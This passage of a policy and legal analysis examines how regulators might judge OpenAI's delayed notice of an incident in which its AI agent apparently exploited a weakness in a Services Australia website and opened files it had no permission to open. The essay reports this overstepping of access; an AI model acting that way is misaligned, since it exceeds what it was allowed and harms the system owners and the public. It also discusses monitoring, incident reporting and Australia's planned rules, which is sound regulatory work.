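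The standard of prudence is much harder to establish. SiliconANGLE reported in September that OpenAI had said neither the company nor the industry had a standard for reporting misalignment (model behaviour the developer did not intend) during training, evaluation and deployment. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had been "trying to come up with a standard to apply to our voluntary actions".

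A supervisor could borrow a standard, as the OCC did for unsigned checks. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* already covered telling other organisations about flaws in their software. Officials could argue that a company prepared to report flaws it had merely noticed should be at least as quick to report one that its own agent had used. OpenAI could answer that the policy was for researchers and software vendors, and that an incident discovered in old training records needed more checking. Both arguments are reasonable, and the supervisor's is probably better, but it is an argument by analogy with no earlier case to support it.

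OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment on 16 September, six days after the email. According to Tom's Hardware, cases that affect third parties go on a "Slow Track", with an initial notice as soon as possible. The framework came too late to be the standard for the August case. It could bind OpenAI in a later case under the notified-standard draft, though "as soon as possible" is vague enough to leave much room for dispute.

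Kwon's apology is evidence of what OpenAI now thinks it should have done, but weaker evidence of what careful developers accepted in August. The company's improvements would help even less in an American court, where a party generally cannot prove negligence by pointing to precautions the defendant took later. The supervisor could still use the improvements if OpenAI claimed that faster notice was impossible. Kwon told the inquiry that real-time monitoring had let the company alert the New South Wales government to another incident within 48 hours.

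The public facts support the harm element least. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. ITPro reported that the site held no individual private or financial data, although the agent viewed non-public aggregate statistics and file names. Nothing public shows material damage to OpenAI's finances, so the copied rule would not apply. The notified-standard draft wouldn't apply either, because nobody died, no damage approached $1 billion, and no public evidence shows that OpenAI had lost the lasting ability to stop the agent.

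The Horne draft might apply. The weakness in the website may have remained open for the 29 days in which OpenAI knew about it and Services Australia did not, and somebody else could have found it. Whether this possible risk to the public was abnormal depends on how hard the weakness was to find and what a stranger could have done with it, and the public accounts do not establish either. Without those facts, nobody could show that the delay, as opposed to the incident, materially raised the probability of something worse.

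OpenAI had no notice. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, a Reuters report from November, says that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that they could choose whether to notify. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported that the agent had broken no current law, but did not say whose legal opinion that was. The federal police had opened no investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

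A supervisor with the notified-standard draft and no reporting rule would therefore lose this case, and a supervisor with the Horne draft would have a doubtful one. This is a reason to keep incident reporting out of the open-ended duty and give it a specific rule. Legislators can foresee the need for reporting, a deadline is easy to write, and a breach of it is easy to prove. If a 72-hour limit like New York's had covered this incident and started on 12 August, it would have run out on 15 August, and officials would have needed only two dates to prove a breach.

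Australia is taking roughly this approach. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the incident, including mandatory reporting within a fixed time, and said it would create an AI safety regulator and introduce legislation in 2027. The length of the deadline was still unclear. Companies that report on time are expected to get some protection from penalties, which seems wise, because a company that fears a fine for the incident has a reason to delay its report by continuing to validate the facts.

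UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of reporting by the Guardian, lists six obligations that the Australian government will consider for AI companies. They would have to maintain security controls at every stage, identify and manage serious risks, report incidents quickly, give independent evaluators access, publish safety frameworks, and respond to changes in standards and rules. Most of these are broad enough to serve as notified standards, if the regulator specifies what counts as managing a risk.

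The review also suggested considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm. It would apply to a company whose model had carried out harmful actions if the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop them. This is closer to the Horne draft than to the notified-standard draft, except that the harmful action must already have happened. The offence's reach would depend on how the drafters define "harmful". The Medicare incident would test that definition, since the agent opened files it had no permission to open, but no patient has been shown to be worse off.
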